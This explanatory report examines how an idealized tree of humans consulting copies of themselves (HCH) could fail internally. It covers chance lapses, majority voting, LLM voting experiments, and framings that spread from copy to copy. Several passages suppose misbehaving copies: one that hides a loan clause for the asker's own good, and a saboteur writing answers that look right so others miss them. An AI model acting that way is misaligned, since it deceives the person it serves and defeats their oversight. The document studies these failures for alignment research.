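# How an idealized tree of humans consulting copies of themselves (HCH) could fail from within

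## The tree of consulted copies and what counts as a failure inside it

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. A person answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers every question exactly as that person would if they had the machine too. In effect, the person consults a copy of themselves, which can consult further copies, and so on. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined HCH in January 2016 and later reposted the definition in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). He offered it as the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly the view they would reach if they could think a question through far more fully than any single person can. He also said that it had plenty of problems.

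Some of those problems concern how to build the tree, but others would remain even in a perfectly built one, where every copy is an exact replica of a careful and decent person.

### Building the tree

The definition looks circular, so it helps to start from the bottom. Let q be a question. Then:

- HCH_0(q) is the person's answer to q with no help.
- HCH_(n+1)(q) is the person's answer to q when they may consult HCH_n.

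HCH_1 is therefore a person who can consult unaided copies of themselves, and HCH_2 is a person who can consult copies who can themselves consult unaided copies. Each consultation starts a fresh copy with the original's memories and character. That copy reads its question, works on it for a limited time, such as an hour or a day, writes an answer and stops. The copy at the top, who receives the outside question and gives the final answer, is called the root.

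HCH assumes that whoever asks a question gets the answer at once, however much work the copies below do to produce it. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a survey by the research organisation Ought, gives the reason for this assumption: if consultations took real time, the root's own time limit would cap the work of the entire tree.

Ought illustrates the process with the question "What is 351 × 5019?" Here is one way HCH_2 could answer it if each copy has time for only a short sum.

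1. The root splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1, and asks two questions: "What is 300 × 5019?" and "What is 50 × 5019?"
2. The copy who receives 300 × 5019 asks "What is 3 × 5019?" The copy who receives 50 × 5019 asks "What is 5 × 5019?"
3. Two copies at the lowest level, who can consult nobody, work these out and return 15,057 and 25,095.
4. The copies above them add the missing zeros and return 1,505,700 and 250,950.
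5. The root adds these to 5,019 and answers 1,761,669.

Five copies took part, and the two at the bottom did not know why anyone needed the value of 3 × 5019. That ignorance is harmless in arithmetic, but it matters much more when the question is about medicine or strategy.

Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, described a case closer to research. A person cannot prove a mathematical conjecture but sees that they could with three lemmas. They send each lemma to a copy, who may send further lemmas to other copies, until the lemmas are simple enough to prove directly. The copies then pass their proofs back up the tree. Because copies in different branches do not communicate, the tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

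The person also has to use the machine sensibly. If they forward every question unchanged, they create an endless chain of copies who do no work. Vaniver suggested answering whatever one can, dividing the rest, and sending a record of earlier questions with each new one so that copies can notice when they are repeating them. A copy who gets stuck can also report that.

Any tree that someone could run needs a limit. Ought treats HCH as the unbounded case and proposes budgets for the rest. Each copy receives an allowance of consultations, assigns part of it to each question it sends down, and gets back whatever the copies below did not use. Even modest limits allow enormous trees. If every copy asks k questions, HCH_n contains 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ sessions. The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano what a tree could do with ten levels, ten questions per copy and a day for each session, which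 comes to about 1.1 billion sessions, or about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could refer to data without reading all of it. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter was not persuaded, because one day is too short for a person to become fluent even in calculus.

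### Weak and strong HCH

The tree above is weak HCH, in which each copy gets one question and returns one answer. Strong HCH allows richer exchanges, such as continued conversation with a copy. The name "HCH" on its own causes some confusion because many people use it for the weak version, while Christiano came to use it for the strong one. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Alex Zhu wrote and Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, points out this mismatch.

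Ought describes how the conversations could work. When the asker starts a copy, they get a label, such as @1, for that copy in its fresh state. When they send a message to @1, they get a reply and a second label, @2, for the same copy after the exchange. The asker can continue from @2, or go back to @1 and try a different opening, as often as they like. They can also include a label in a message, which lets another copy continue the conversation.

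Labels can also stand for data. No copy could read a list of a million items in fifteen minutes, but a copy can receive a label for the list, open a small part, and pass labels for the other parts to further copies. Ought points out that consultation and labels together can carry out any computation, with each copy doing one step. In Zhu's description of strong HCH, the copies can also read and write to a shared memory. He thought this might let a tree learn calculus and design a rocket even if its person knew no calculus, though he said he was somewhat confused about the details. In weak HCH, every copy of that person would start the day knowing no calculus.

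These additions bring risks as well as benefits. A message that can carry a whole theory to a copy can also carry a bad argument, and a tree that can run any program can run programs its person would never have approved.

### HCH as a fixed point

Another definition of HCH drops the levels and starts with a table T that lists an answer to every possible question. (If messages have a maximum length, the table is finite, though absurdly large.) A map F turns T into a new table, F(T), which lists the answer the person would give to each question if they could consult T freely.

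Begin with the person's unaided answers, HCH_0, and each application of F adds a level: F(HCH_0) is HCH_1, F(HCH_1) is HCH_2, and so on. Unbounded HCH is a table that F leaves unchanged, so that F(T) = T. A person who consults this table gives, for every question, the answer that the table already contains. Mathematicians call such a table a fixed point of F. (If the person's answers vary by chance, each entry in the table becomes a set of probabilities, and the idea carries over.)

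A map can have more than one fixed point. If the person always answers "Is this plan safe?" by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply, then a table with the entry "yes" is a fixed point, and so is a table with the entry "no". If the person instead always contradicts the machine, neither entry gives a fixed point, and the answer flips each time the tree gains a level. Neither problem arises if the person only asks questions simpler than the one they were given, so that every chain of questions ends. Questions they answer without help then have the same answer in every fixed point, as do questions that depend only on those, and so on through the whole table.

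cousin_it raised a nastier possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer again. A table filled with that text would satisfy the definition perfectly. Christiano agreed that when chains of questions may never end, the definition picks out a class of solutions and not a single one. If the class contained a bad solution, he wrote, someone would have to do the work of ruling it out. A finite tree offers some protection, because its answers start from the unaided copies at the bottom, and one of the copies would have to come up with the brainwashing text before it could spread. A training process that only rewards agreement between a model and a person who consults that model has no such starting point built in.

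### Why a fault in the ideal matters

Nobody can run a billion perfect simulations of a person, but HCH matters because a training method called iterated amplification tries to approximate it. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. In the version he calls imitative amplification, developers train M to imitate Amp(M). Consulting the improved M lets the human do more, so the developers train M to imitate the more capable Amp(M), and repeat.

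Amp does to a model what F does to a table. If the training always succeeded, M would end up at a fixed point of Amp, which is HCH. Hubinger says this holds only in an unreachable limit, with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. But the developers are still aiming at that limit. Better training would bring the model closer to HCH but would not remove any fault in HCH itself.

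Alignment researchers call this a question of outer alignment. A training target is outer aligned if a system that hit it exactly would do what its designers want. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a system that pursues the target at all. Hubinger argues that the outer alignment of imitative amplification depends on whether HCH is aligned, which is likely to depend heavily on which people are in the tree and what policy they follow. He is hopeful because designers can choose and instruct those people, but he grants that the people might carry out a misaligned policy by accident or on purpose. Researchers still disagree about whether HCH is a safe target.

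Instructions also have a drawback. Christiano observed that a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect their interests. He left open whether a prudent person could make it both capable and likely to reflect their interests.

### Wrong answers, unwanted aims and poor imitations

When a system trained in this way gives a bad answer, the cause could be any of three quite different things.

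The tree can give a wrong answer even when every copy in it wants the right one. Suppose the copy who multiplies 3 by 5019 forgets to carry a digit and returns 15,037. The copy above appends two zeros, and the root adds up the parts and gets 1,759,669, which is wrong even though the other four copies made no mistakes in their own sums. Ought notes that a mistake lower down can affect the result when the copies who use it are not careful enough, while a mistake by the root always spoils the answer because there is no copy above the root to catch it.

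**The tree works towards something that its person would reject.** Suppose someone asks whether to sign a loan agreement. The copy who reviews the fees becomes convinced that the person should sign for their own good, and leaves out a clause that might discourage them. Every figure in the final answer may be correct. But if the person later read the full record of the work, they would say they never wanted to be treated this way, rather than see the omission as a mistake.

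**The trained imitation departs from the tree.** Suppose a model learns to multiply six-digit numbers as a person with helpers would, but guesses when given twelve-digit numbers. A real tree would split the numbers up and get the right answer. Christiano gave the imitation its own notation. For a prediction algorithm P, he defined HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He distinguished this from P's prediction of HCH itself, which would generally be more accurate but harder to implement.

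Internal failures are the wrong answers and unwanted aims that would persist if perfect simulations of the person replaced every model in the system. The twelve-digit guesses would disappear, so they are approximation errors. The forgotten digit and the missing clause could both remain, because they came from people acting as they really would.

The loan example also shows why alignment researchers care about more than accuracy. Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* lists things he would like an AI system to help him do, among them finding and correcting his own mistakes in building it, staying informed about its behaviour, clarifying his preferences and keeping effective control of his resources. This report follows Christiano in calling a system corrigible if it is honest and cooperative towards the person it serves and willing to accept correction from them. Other writers often use the word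 more narrowly, for example to mean not resisting an off-switch. A corrigible tree can still get a multiplication wrong, but it will not hide its working, so the person can ask it to check. The copy in the loan example denied the person that chance by leaving out the clause.

Each copy in the tree serves the copy who asked it the question. Ought sums up the intended behaviour as "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." Even if every copy followed that rule, this would not guarantee that the tree as a whole was corrigible. No copy sees the whole tree, and Ought worries that a large computation could break down even though no copy takes a step that looks like a mistake from its own position.

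Internal failures can start in several ways. If a copy misbehaves by chance once in a million sessions, a tree of a billion sessions will contain about a thousand such failures. A framing or a mood can pass from one copy to the next and shape the answers of a whole branch. A question can contain an argument or a threat that stops its reader from answering in good faith. Designers can limit the length of messages to keep such questions out, but copies who see very little may be unable to solve hard problems. Well-meaning copies can carry out a harmful program together, each doing one small step, without any of them sharing its goal. A person who deliberates through a million sessions may reach conclusions they would have rejected at the start. The tree can also keep producing careful answers to sub-questions that no longer help answer the root question.

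## One copy in a million misbehaves by chance

Christiano expects copies of himself to cooperate almost every day. In his example, he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. One person is unlikely ever to have such a day, because a million days is more than 2,700 years, but a large tree can use a million person-days on a single question.

Suppose each copy asks ten sub-questions and the tree has six levels below the root. The tree then contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 copies. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of misbehaving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one misbehaves is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,111,111, or about 67%. With a seventh level, at least one copy almost certainly misbehaves.

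### When one lapse spoils the answer

Nobody can catch a lapse at the root, but the root is only one of 1,111,111 copies. About 90% of the copies are at the bottom of the tree, so a chance lapse will most likely happen there, where copies higher up can catch it.

Suppose every copy who receives a bad answer has a 50% chance of noticing and asking again. A lapse at the bottom has to get past six readers, which happens one time in 64. Each level has ten times as many copies as the level above it, but its lapses are only half as likely to get through, so the expected number of lapses that reach the final answer is

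0.000001 × (1 + 5 + 25 + … + 15,625) ≈ 0.02.

The risk falls from 67% to about 2%. If readers catch nine bad answers in ten, it falls to about seven in a million.

These figures are optimistic because they assume each reader has an independent chance of noticing a bad answer. The copy who asked the question is best placed to spot a problem with the answer, and copies further up see only what that copy concluded from it. Some answers are also much harder to check than others. A claimed factorisation can be confirmed by multiplying the factors, but checking a report that none of forty documents mentions a safety problem takes as much work as producing it did. A copy who wants to do damage also has a whole day to write something that looks right.

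Systems of several AI agents offer some evidence about how groups absorb errors. *MASIF* (2026) classified local errors in such systems by what happened to them afterwards. In 20.3% of cases the agent corrected its own error, and in 14.3% it worked around the problem itself. These were among the most common kinds of recovery, apart from a catch-all category that included retries and lucky coincidences. Self-correction would help with a forgotten digit, but a copy who intends the damage will not correct it, so another copy has to.

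Depth has a drawback here as well as a benefit. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) points out that an error in a short-lived agent's working memory disappears when that agent stops, while an error in the root's memory stays. But useful information disappears too. In the paper's data, when a search gave an AI research agent a single result, the agent used it in its next turn only 57% of the time. If each copy passed on warnings at that rate, a warning that had to pass through five copies would reach the root about 6% of the time. A careful person would presumably pass on warnings more reliably than an AI agent uses search results, but the losses would still multiply with each level.

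### Combining copies

Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which combines copies into a group meant to be about as capable as one copy but far less likely to fail by chance. He models each copy as a random draw that is an adversary with probability ε and otherwise behaves well on every question.

The simplest group is three copies who answer the same question and take a majority vote. If each fails 0.1% of the time, independently, then the majority fails only when at least two of them do:

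3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003, or 0.0003%.

For small ε this is roughly 3ε². If a group of three replaced every copy in the tree above, each group would fail about three times in a trillion, and the chance that at least one group in the tree fails would be about one in 300,000.

Iterated amplification would alternate between making the system more capable, which multiplies the failure rate, and making it more reliable. Suppose a person with ten helpers fails if any of the eleven lapses, which raises the failure rate from ε to about 11ε. A majority vote among three such teams brings it down to about 3 × (11ε)², or 363ε². This is lower than ε only if ε is below about 0.3%. A lapse rate of one in a million would fall to about four in ten billion, but a rate of 1% would rise to about 3% and keep rising with each round. Voting also makes the system somewhat less capable, because the copies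 spend part of their time on it. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that the gains would outweigh the losses.

Errors by perfect copies are also not necessarily independent. If three exact simulations start in the same state, read the same words and include no randomness, they will all give the same answer. The vote helps only if the cause of the lapse varies between copies. Designers could, for example, start the copies from different days in the person's life or include the random noise of a real brain.

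### Why long answers are harder to vote on

Voting works well on a question like "Does this contract charge a fee for early repayment?" because there is one right answer, and copies who are behaving well will usually agree on it. But if three copies each write a business plan, they may produce three different plans, all of them good. If one copy misbehaves, two good plans and one bad one get one vote each, so the vote can't identify the bad plan.

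Christiano therefore proposed that the three copies talk for a while before each suggests an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which each copy can support any number of suggestions, and the group picks at random among those with the most support. The chance that exactly one of the three has lapsed is about 3ε. If the other two cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones, the bad one wins a third of the time and the group fails with probability ε, just like a single copy. If they can distinguish them well enough that the bad one wins only a tenth of the time, the failure rate falls to about 0.3ε. Groups made up of groups can lower it further.

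Reducing the failure rate depends on this ability to recognise a good answer. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If copies with good answers cannot agree with one another, there may be nothing to distinguish the bad answer from the others, in which case no voting scheme can get the failure rate below 1%.

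When work takes several steps, the group also needs a shared plan that any member could continue. If the group adopts the first step of one copy's plan, that copy may be the only one who understands where the plan leads, and the other two could not carry on if that copy lapsed at the second step. A shared plan also keeps the tree to a manageable size. The tree of 1.1 million copies grows to 3.3 million if the three members of every group agree on a single list of ten sub-questions, but to about 2.3 billion if each member sends out their own ten.

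A lapsed copy can also do harm without winning the vote, by tipping the group towards the weaker of two honest suggestions. Christiano thought that his scheme would fail if the adversary were much smarter than the other members. This is less of a danger in HCH because all the copies are equally able. In a later proposal for filtering out harmful work, he returned to a yes-or-no question by having copies vote only on whether a piece of work was problematic.

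### Questions that every copy gets wrong

Copies can fail together as well as by chance. Suppose that 1% of questions make every copy fail, and that on all other questions each copy fails 0.1% of the time by chance. A single copy fails on about 1.1% of questions. A majority vote of three copies fails on about 1.0003%, and a majority vote of a thousand would still fail on 1%. Engineers call a failure with a shared source a common-cause failure. Two backup generators protect a hospital if one generator is faulty, but not against a flood if both are in the basement.

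Voting can even make matters worse. If each copy independently goes wrong on a question 60% of the time, a majority of three goes wrong about 65% of the time.

Copies of one person are especially prone to this problem because they have the same education, blind spots and false memories. If the person wrongly believes that two medicines are safe to take together, a thousand copies will believe it too, and their agreement will look reassuring. Christiano's model of reliability leaves these cases out, because in it chance determines whether a copy is good or bad before anyone reads the question. He treated inputs that make every copy misbehave as a separate problem, security amplification.

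### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested how long a task a large language model (LLM), a program trained to produce text, could complete with the help of voting. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the researchers required every move to be right.

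Each fresh call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, handled one move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that determines the next move. The model replied with a move and the resulting position, which went into the prompt for the next move. For every move, the system collected replies until one led the others by three votes. It discarded replies that were very long or badly formatted, since both tended to go with confused reasoning.

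If the right reply has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the right reply is the first to lead by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 99.9%, roughly the accuracy of the model's shorter replies, then without voting the model would have a 37% chance of making a thousand correct moves in a row and essentially no chance of making a million. A lead of two votes would raise the chance of a perfect million-move run to about 35%, and a lead of three to about 99.9%. The system finished the puzzle without an error.

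The puzzle suits this method well. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) examined a version with shuffled disk labels and attributed language models' failures to small random errors that build up, not to a failure of reasoning. But the errors of Meyerson and colleagues' model were not fully independent. One move needed 18 votes because the model kept misreading which disk was on top of a peg. In an earlier check of 10,000 sampled moves, there were none that the model got wrong in both of two runs. That is good evidence against widespread shared errors, but a sample that small could easily miss a single hard move in a million.

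Copies in HCH would have to do much more than this model did. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out which sub-questions to ask. Each step had one right move, so the system could count votes by looking for exact matches. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from having the insight to find one, and mostly leave insight to future work. In a preliminary experiment, they let the model break multiplication problems into smaller ones and vote on how to break them up as well as on the results. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is closer to HCH, but each multiplication problem still has only one right answer.

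The experiment also did not test Christiano's discussion among copies, because none of the replies was an attempt to persuade another copy. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the million-step result as a case of decomposition plus random redundancy. It excludes debate between models from its theory because debaters can be persuasive and confidently wrong. The experiment also included no saboteur, whose answers could be short and perfectly formatted.

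Voting can fail even on a puzzle with a known strategy and a single right answer at each step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, in which equal numbers of red and blue pieces swap sides on a narrow board. They gave the model the strategy and asked for one move per call. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with eleven pieces a side, 16% with twelve, and none with thirteen, even though that version takes only 195 moves.

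The model was almost always right on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. It typically lost count in a long row of identical pieces and left one out. On those moves, extra votes made the wrong answer more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé doubted that throwing away suspicious replies would solve this, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

Asking for the same move in different ways did help. When the votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and pooled the predictions. With thirteen pieces a side, this raised the success rate from zero to 76%. A tree of copies could do something similar by approaching a sub-question from several directions instead of repeating it word for word. They also found that different models tended to get different moves wrong, which suggests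 combining models. The HCH equivalent would be a tree containing several different people, since copies of one person will tend to find the same questions hard.

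## A framing or mood that spreads from copy to copy

A copy who would never go wrong alone can go wrong because of what another copy wrote. The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner gave the example of a person who reads very sad text and then writes very sad text. Suppose the root is researching malaria and sends out a sub-question full of despair about how many children have died. The copy who reads it becomes sad too and sends sad questions to the copies below. A whole branch of the tree is then working in a state of mind that the person would not have chosen for the job, even though nobody has made a factual mistake or tried to do harm.

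Steiner assumed a finite tree of perfect simulations, gave each copy about two weeks and mostly discussed weak HCH.

### Why attractors look like human nature

Steiner described the sad texts as an attractor, a set of messages such that a copy who receives one tends to send another from the same set. The set has to be small compared with all the messages a person could write, because the set of all messages would trivially qualify. The empty message is an attractor if the person does nothing when they have nothing to do. Some attractors would be welcome, since careful answers may help their readers write careful answers.

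The messages in an attractor can vary, and Steiner thought that lasting attractors would repair themselves. If a message strays a little from the pattern, the reader's natural reaction brings the next message back toward it. For example, someone who receives a heartbreaking letter with one cheerful paragraph may still feel sad and write a reply with no cheerful paragraph.

A brainwashing code has no such protection. Suppose a code of a thousand characters works only if every character is right, and readers copy each one correctly 99.9% of the time. The code survives one reader about 37% of the time and five readers less than 1% of the time. A garbled version has no effect, so nobody restores the original. Readers could avoid errors by pasting the text, but something in it would first have to make them want to. Steiner concluded that a precise pattern of flashing lights would make a terrible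 attractor, and that the more durable ones would look like ordinary human nature, exaggerated. This makes cousin_it's "universal answer" less likely to be a strange string of symbols and more likely to be something that people enjoy, fear or find convincing.

### Questions going down and answers coming up

A copy writes their first sub-question before receiving any answers, so that sub-question depends only on the question they were given. The root's question therefore leads to a first sub-question, which leads to another, and so on down the tree. This process applies the same function repeatedly, and attractors are common in such processes.

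Some of these sequences never end. Steiner imagined a person who responds to a question about malaria vaccines by asking about anti-malarial drugs, and vice versa. A working tree has to stop such loops, but this does not rule out the sad text. A line of sad questions can stop after six levels, and all six copies will still have been sad while they worked.

The final answer depends on the replies passed back up the tree. These are harder to describe mathematically, because a copy's answer depends on the question, every reply they receive and their own work. Steiner doubted that receiving replies from any small set could guarantee an answer in the same set for every question. He therefore defined a probable attractor as a set of replies that, when a copy receives them, leads with high probability to an answer in the same set, given some distribution over everything else that affects the person.

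If a probable attractor has a 10% chance of breaking at each level, the pattern lasts about ten levels on average. If the chance instead halves at each level, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the pattern has an 81% chance of never breaking, however deep the tree is. The chance might fall like this if a mood grew stronger as it spread.

### Four kinds of message that might spread

Steiner suggested four candidates:

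- Framings of a problem. A copy who receives the question "Which supplier caused the delay?" will look for a supplier to blame and may never ask whether the schedule was realistic.
- Ideas that spread through ordinary reasoning, such as a convincing argument that the tree should be working on something else, or an apparent solution to the whole problem that seems too important to leave out.
- Emotional style, as in the very sad text.
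- Ideas that lead people to break sensible commitments. A copy who has resolved to send only relevant material might make an exception for an extremely funny joke or a seductive conspiracy theory.

Steiner thought only the last of these might be bad in itself. His broader worry was that messages last in the tree when people are inclined to repeat them, largely regardless of whether they are true or useful. He also saw no reason to expect a single "good reasoning" attractor to suit every question. A style that helps with a proof may not help in judging a person's motives.

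Steiner wondered whether anyone had data on "emotional telephone", in which people pass on a feeling instead of a phrase. *Quantifying the retention of emotions across story retellings* (He, Breithaupt and colleagues, 2023) analysed something close to it. Participants retold short stories in their own words, other participants retold those versions, and a third group retold the results, for a total of 25,728 retellings. The average length fell from 183 words to 50. The emotion and its strength survived, although the original stories never named the emotion. Joy, sadness and embarrassment survived better than disgust or a sense of risk.

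*Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* (Breithaupt, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier experiment in which people preserved how surprising a story was even when they changed what happened in it. This suggests that a feeling can outlast the facts that produced it, which fits Steiner's idea of self-repair. But in both experiments the feeling belonged to the story that people were retelling. The sad text would have to affect how its readers work on a different question, which is harder.

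### When a framing takes over

A small difference in how easily a framing spreads can determine whether it dies out or takes over. The following model illustrates this with invented probabilities.

Each copy reads five answers from the level below. An affected answer passes on the framing with probability a, and a copy also has a 0.001 chance of starting the framing unprompted. If x is the share of affected copies at one level, then the share at the next level up is

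1 − 0.999 × (1 − ax)⁵.

The term (1 − ax) is the chance that one answer does not pass on the framing. A copy avoids the framing only if none of the five answers passes it on and the copy does not adopt it unprompted. After enough levels, the share of copies with the framing settles at a steady value.

| Chance of adopting the framing from an affected answer (a) | Growth per level while the framing is rare (5a) | Eventual share of affected copies |
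|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 68% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 89% |

The threshold is a = 0.2. Below it, each level loses more of the framing than it picks up from the answers it reads, so the framing persists only because a copy occasionally adopts it unprompted. Above it, the framing spreads until most copies have it.

Depth also matters, as Steiner pointed out. With a = 0.4, the root has about a 12% chance of being affected when the tree has six levels below it, and about a 70% chance when it has ten.

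Questions passed down the tree spread a framing differently, because each copy reads only one question. Suppose a copy adopts the framing of a question 90% of the time. If the framing starts only by chance, about 1% of copies at any level far down the tree will have it. But if it starts at the root, 53% of the copies six levels down will still have it. A careless phrase in the root's questions can therefore do more harm than the same phrase further down.

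The majority votes from reliability amplification help, but less than they do with independent errors. If a voting group of three replaces each copy, the framing will rarely start by chance. But if the group sends out a single list of sub-questions, all three members read the same five answers. When a = 0.4 and one of those answers carries the framing, at least two members adopt it 35% of the time, not much below the 40% for a single copy. In a tree with ten levels, voting cuts the root's chance of being affected from 70% to about 0.2%. In a much deeper tree, the framing still eventually affects about 98% of groups.

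Steiner compared attractors with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. Adversarial examples are almost impossible to eliminate, but they may never come up unless an adversary is looking for them. Attractors can arise without an adversary, but a change in conditions can wipe them out. Because of the threshold in the model, advice that made copies a little more wary, lowering a from 0.3 to 0.1, would reduce the affected share from 68% to 0.2%.

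### Chains that forget their evidence

In the model above, a framing spreads like an infection, but a sensible reader also weighs what they read against what they already believe, which can produce a different kind of drift.

In what psychologists call iterated learning, each person learns from what the previous person produced. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain leads if every learner reasons by Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence. They combine it with the likelihood, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, to get a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the evidence. The proof covers any set of hypotheses, though the paper is about languages.

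Suppose a project is failing, and copies can blame either technical problems or bad management. Before reading anything, a copy gives the technical view a probability of 0.8 and the management view 0.2. Whichever view a copy holds, its report points to that view 90% of the time and to the other 10% of the time. The next copy reads only that report.

- After a report that points to technical trouble, the probability of the technical view is (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 97%.
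- After a report that points to bad management, it is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 31%.

Suppose each copy then samples from the posterior, adopting each view with the probability the posterior gives it. If the first copy holds the management view, the next copy adopts the technical view with probability 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.97, or about 37%. Over the following copies, this rises to 57%, 68%, 74% and 77%, and after ten copies it is almost exactly 80%. If the first copy holds the technical view instead, the probability starts at 91% and falls towards the same 80%.

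Both chains end at the prior, with 80% of copies holding the technical view. At that point, about 7.5% of copies have changed from the technical view to the management view and about 7.5% have changed the other way, so the proportions stay the same. Griffiths and Kalish proved that such chains end at the prior for any prior and almost any likelihoods, whatever the first learner saw. More informative reports slow the process down but do not change where it ends. The exception is when the hypotheses can never be confused with each other, because then no learner changes their mind.

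The first copy may have had excellent evidence of bad management, but ten copies later the answer is the one a person would have given without looking at the project. This happens even though every copy reasoned correctly from what they read.

Copies might instead adopt the most probable view rather than sample. In this example, they would then believe every report, and the chain would spend half its time on each view despite the 80–20 prior. With a prior of 95–5, a report of bad management would still leave the technical view more probable, at 68%. Every later copy would then adopt the technical view, and the management view would disappear. Griffiths and Kalish found that chains of this kind generally favour the hypotheses with the highest priors, but that the outcome also depends on how noisy the messages are and how much the hypotheses overlap.

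Kalish and Griffiths, with the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, tested the theory on 288 students in 2007. Each student saw horizontal bars of different lengths and used a slider to set the height of a vertical bar to match a hidden rule. They practised with feedback on 50 bars and then answered without feedback. Each student's answers became the next student's practice material, although none of them knew this. The students formed 32 chains of nine. Depending on the chain, the first student learned that longer bars meant taller ones, that longer bars meant shorter ones, a U-shaped rule, or random pairings.

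Earlier experiments had shown that people expect longer to mean taller. Students ended up with that rule in 28 of the 32 chains, including most of those that began with random pairings. Three chains settled on the opposite rule and one did not settle. The drift took only a few students, so something similar could happen in a tree that isn't very deep. But nobody in these chains could look at the original material or ask how an earlier student had reached an answer.

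Chains of learners behave better when new information keeps arriving. *When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) cites work by two of its authors in which learners also received information from the world they were describing. Those chains ended up closer to the posterior, so the evidence did affect the result. This suggests attaching the project's records to each sub-question in HCH instead of a summary, so that copies could learn from the evidence as well as from each other, though every copy would have more to read.

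### Reading several answers at once

A copy who divides a problem into parts reads several answers, which changes the mathematics of how a framing or mood spreads. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) models learners who hear sentences from several people but must settle on one language.

In one of his examples, learners have a 60–40 prior in favour of the first of two languages. Each learner hears three sentences, each with a 5% chance of pointing to the wrong language. If all three come from the same speaker, 60% of the population ends up using the first language, as Griffiths and Kalish would predict. If they can come from different speakers, about 98% end up using it, even with a prior of 51–49. But in this case the result also depends on the starting point. If fewer than about 45% of people use the first language at the beginning, the second takes over,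 although every learner leans towards the first.

This happens because the learners treat the sentences as coming from one speaker. If two sentences point to the first language and one to the second, the learner treats the odd one out as an error. With a 5% error rate, the sentences then favour the first language by 19 to 1, even though they were split only 2 to 1. Each generation therefore exaggerates the majority in the previous one.

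Smith's equations also apply to a simple tree in which each copy reads three answers and nothing else, because branches that do not communicate produce independent answers. If the copies at the bottom follow their 60–40 leaning, the equations give 64% for the favoured view one level up, 75% after three levels and 92% after six, so the person's mild leaning becomes near-certainty without any new evidence.

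If the wording of the root's question led 60% of the copies at the bottom to adopt the less favoured view, that view would take over instead. In both cases the root would see broad agreement and be equally confident in the result.

Smith pointed out that learners might avoid this result if they recognised that different speakers may use different languages. A person in HCH could likewise investigate a disagreement between two copies instead of assuming that one of them made a mistake. This takes time, but it removes the assumption that makes the majority grow.

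### Identical minds and narrow messages

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, questioned whether attractors were a special problem for HCH. People who work on AI alignment also pass ideas from one person to another, and from one week to the next. If a reliable and greatly extended imitation of those people would end up in a strange attractor, she argued, their own research probably will too. If they can find a good solution, the imitation should also find it.

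Steiner agreed that an ordinary life can have probable attractors, but he saw three ways in which HCH differs from one. HCH is a psychological "monoculture", in which everyone has the same mind. Its copies exchange messages that are tiny compared with the memory a person carries from one day to the next. And each copy has to produce something that counts as an answer, which a person doesn't have to do before going to bed.

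He expected the monoculture to make attractors larger, longer-lasting and stranger. In a normal research group, an argument that captivates one member may bore another, who then asks an awkward question, but in HCH an argument that captivates one copy will probably captivate the others. The person's state of mind at the moment of copying matters for the same reason. If they are stuck in an unproductive way of thinking about a problem, every new copy starts out stuck in it.

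Identical copies may also give one another's opinions too much weight. Navarro and colleagues modelled a jury that holds an informal vote before discussing the case. Each juror has seen the same evidence and gives the plaintiff's side a 60% chance of being right. Each can also see the previous juror's vote from the marks left on the notepad, and wrongly treats it as new evidence. By the twelfth juror, the chance of a vote for the plaintiff has risen to 67%. Copies who have read the same documents could easily make this mistake.

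Kosoy thought that designers could deal with much of this. She said copies did not have to produce an answer in any narrow sense. The root could ask, "What are the most useful thoughts about AI alignment I can come up with in a million iterations?" A copy with many iterations left would ask for the result with one fewer iteration, study it and spend the rest of the session improving it. The last copy would think about the topic and write down whatever they had.

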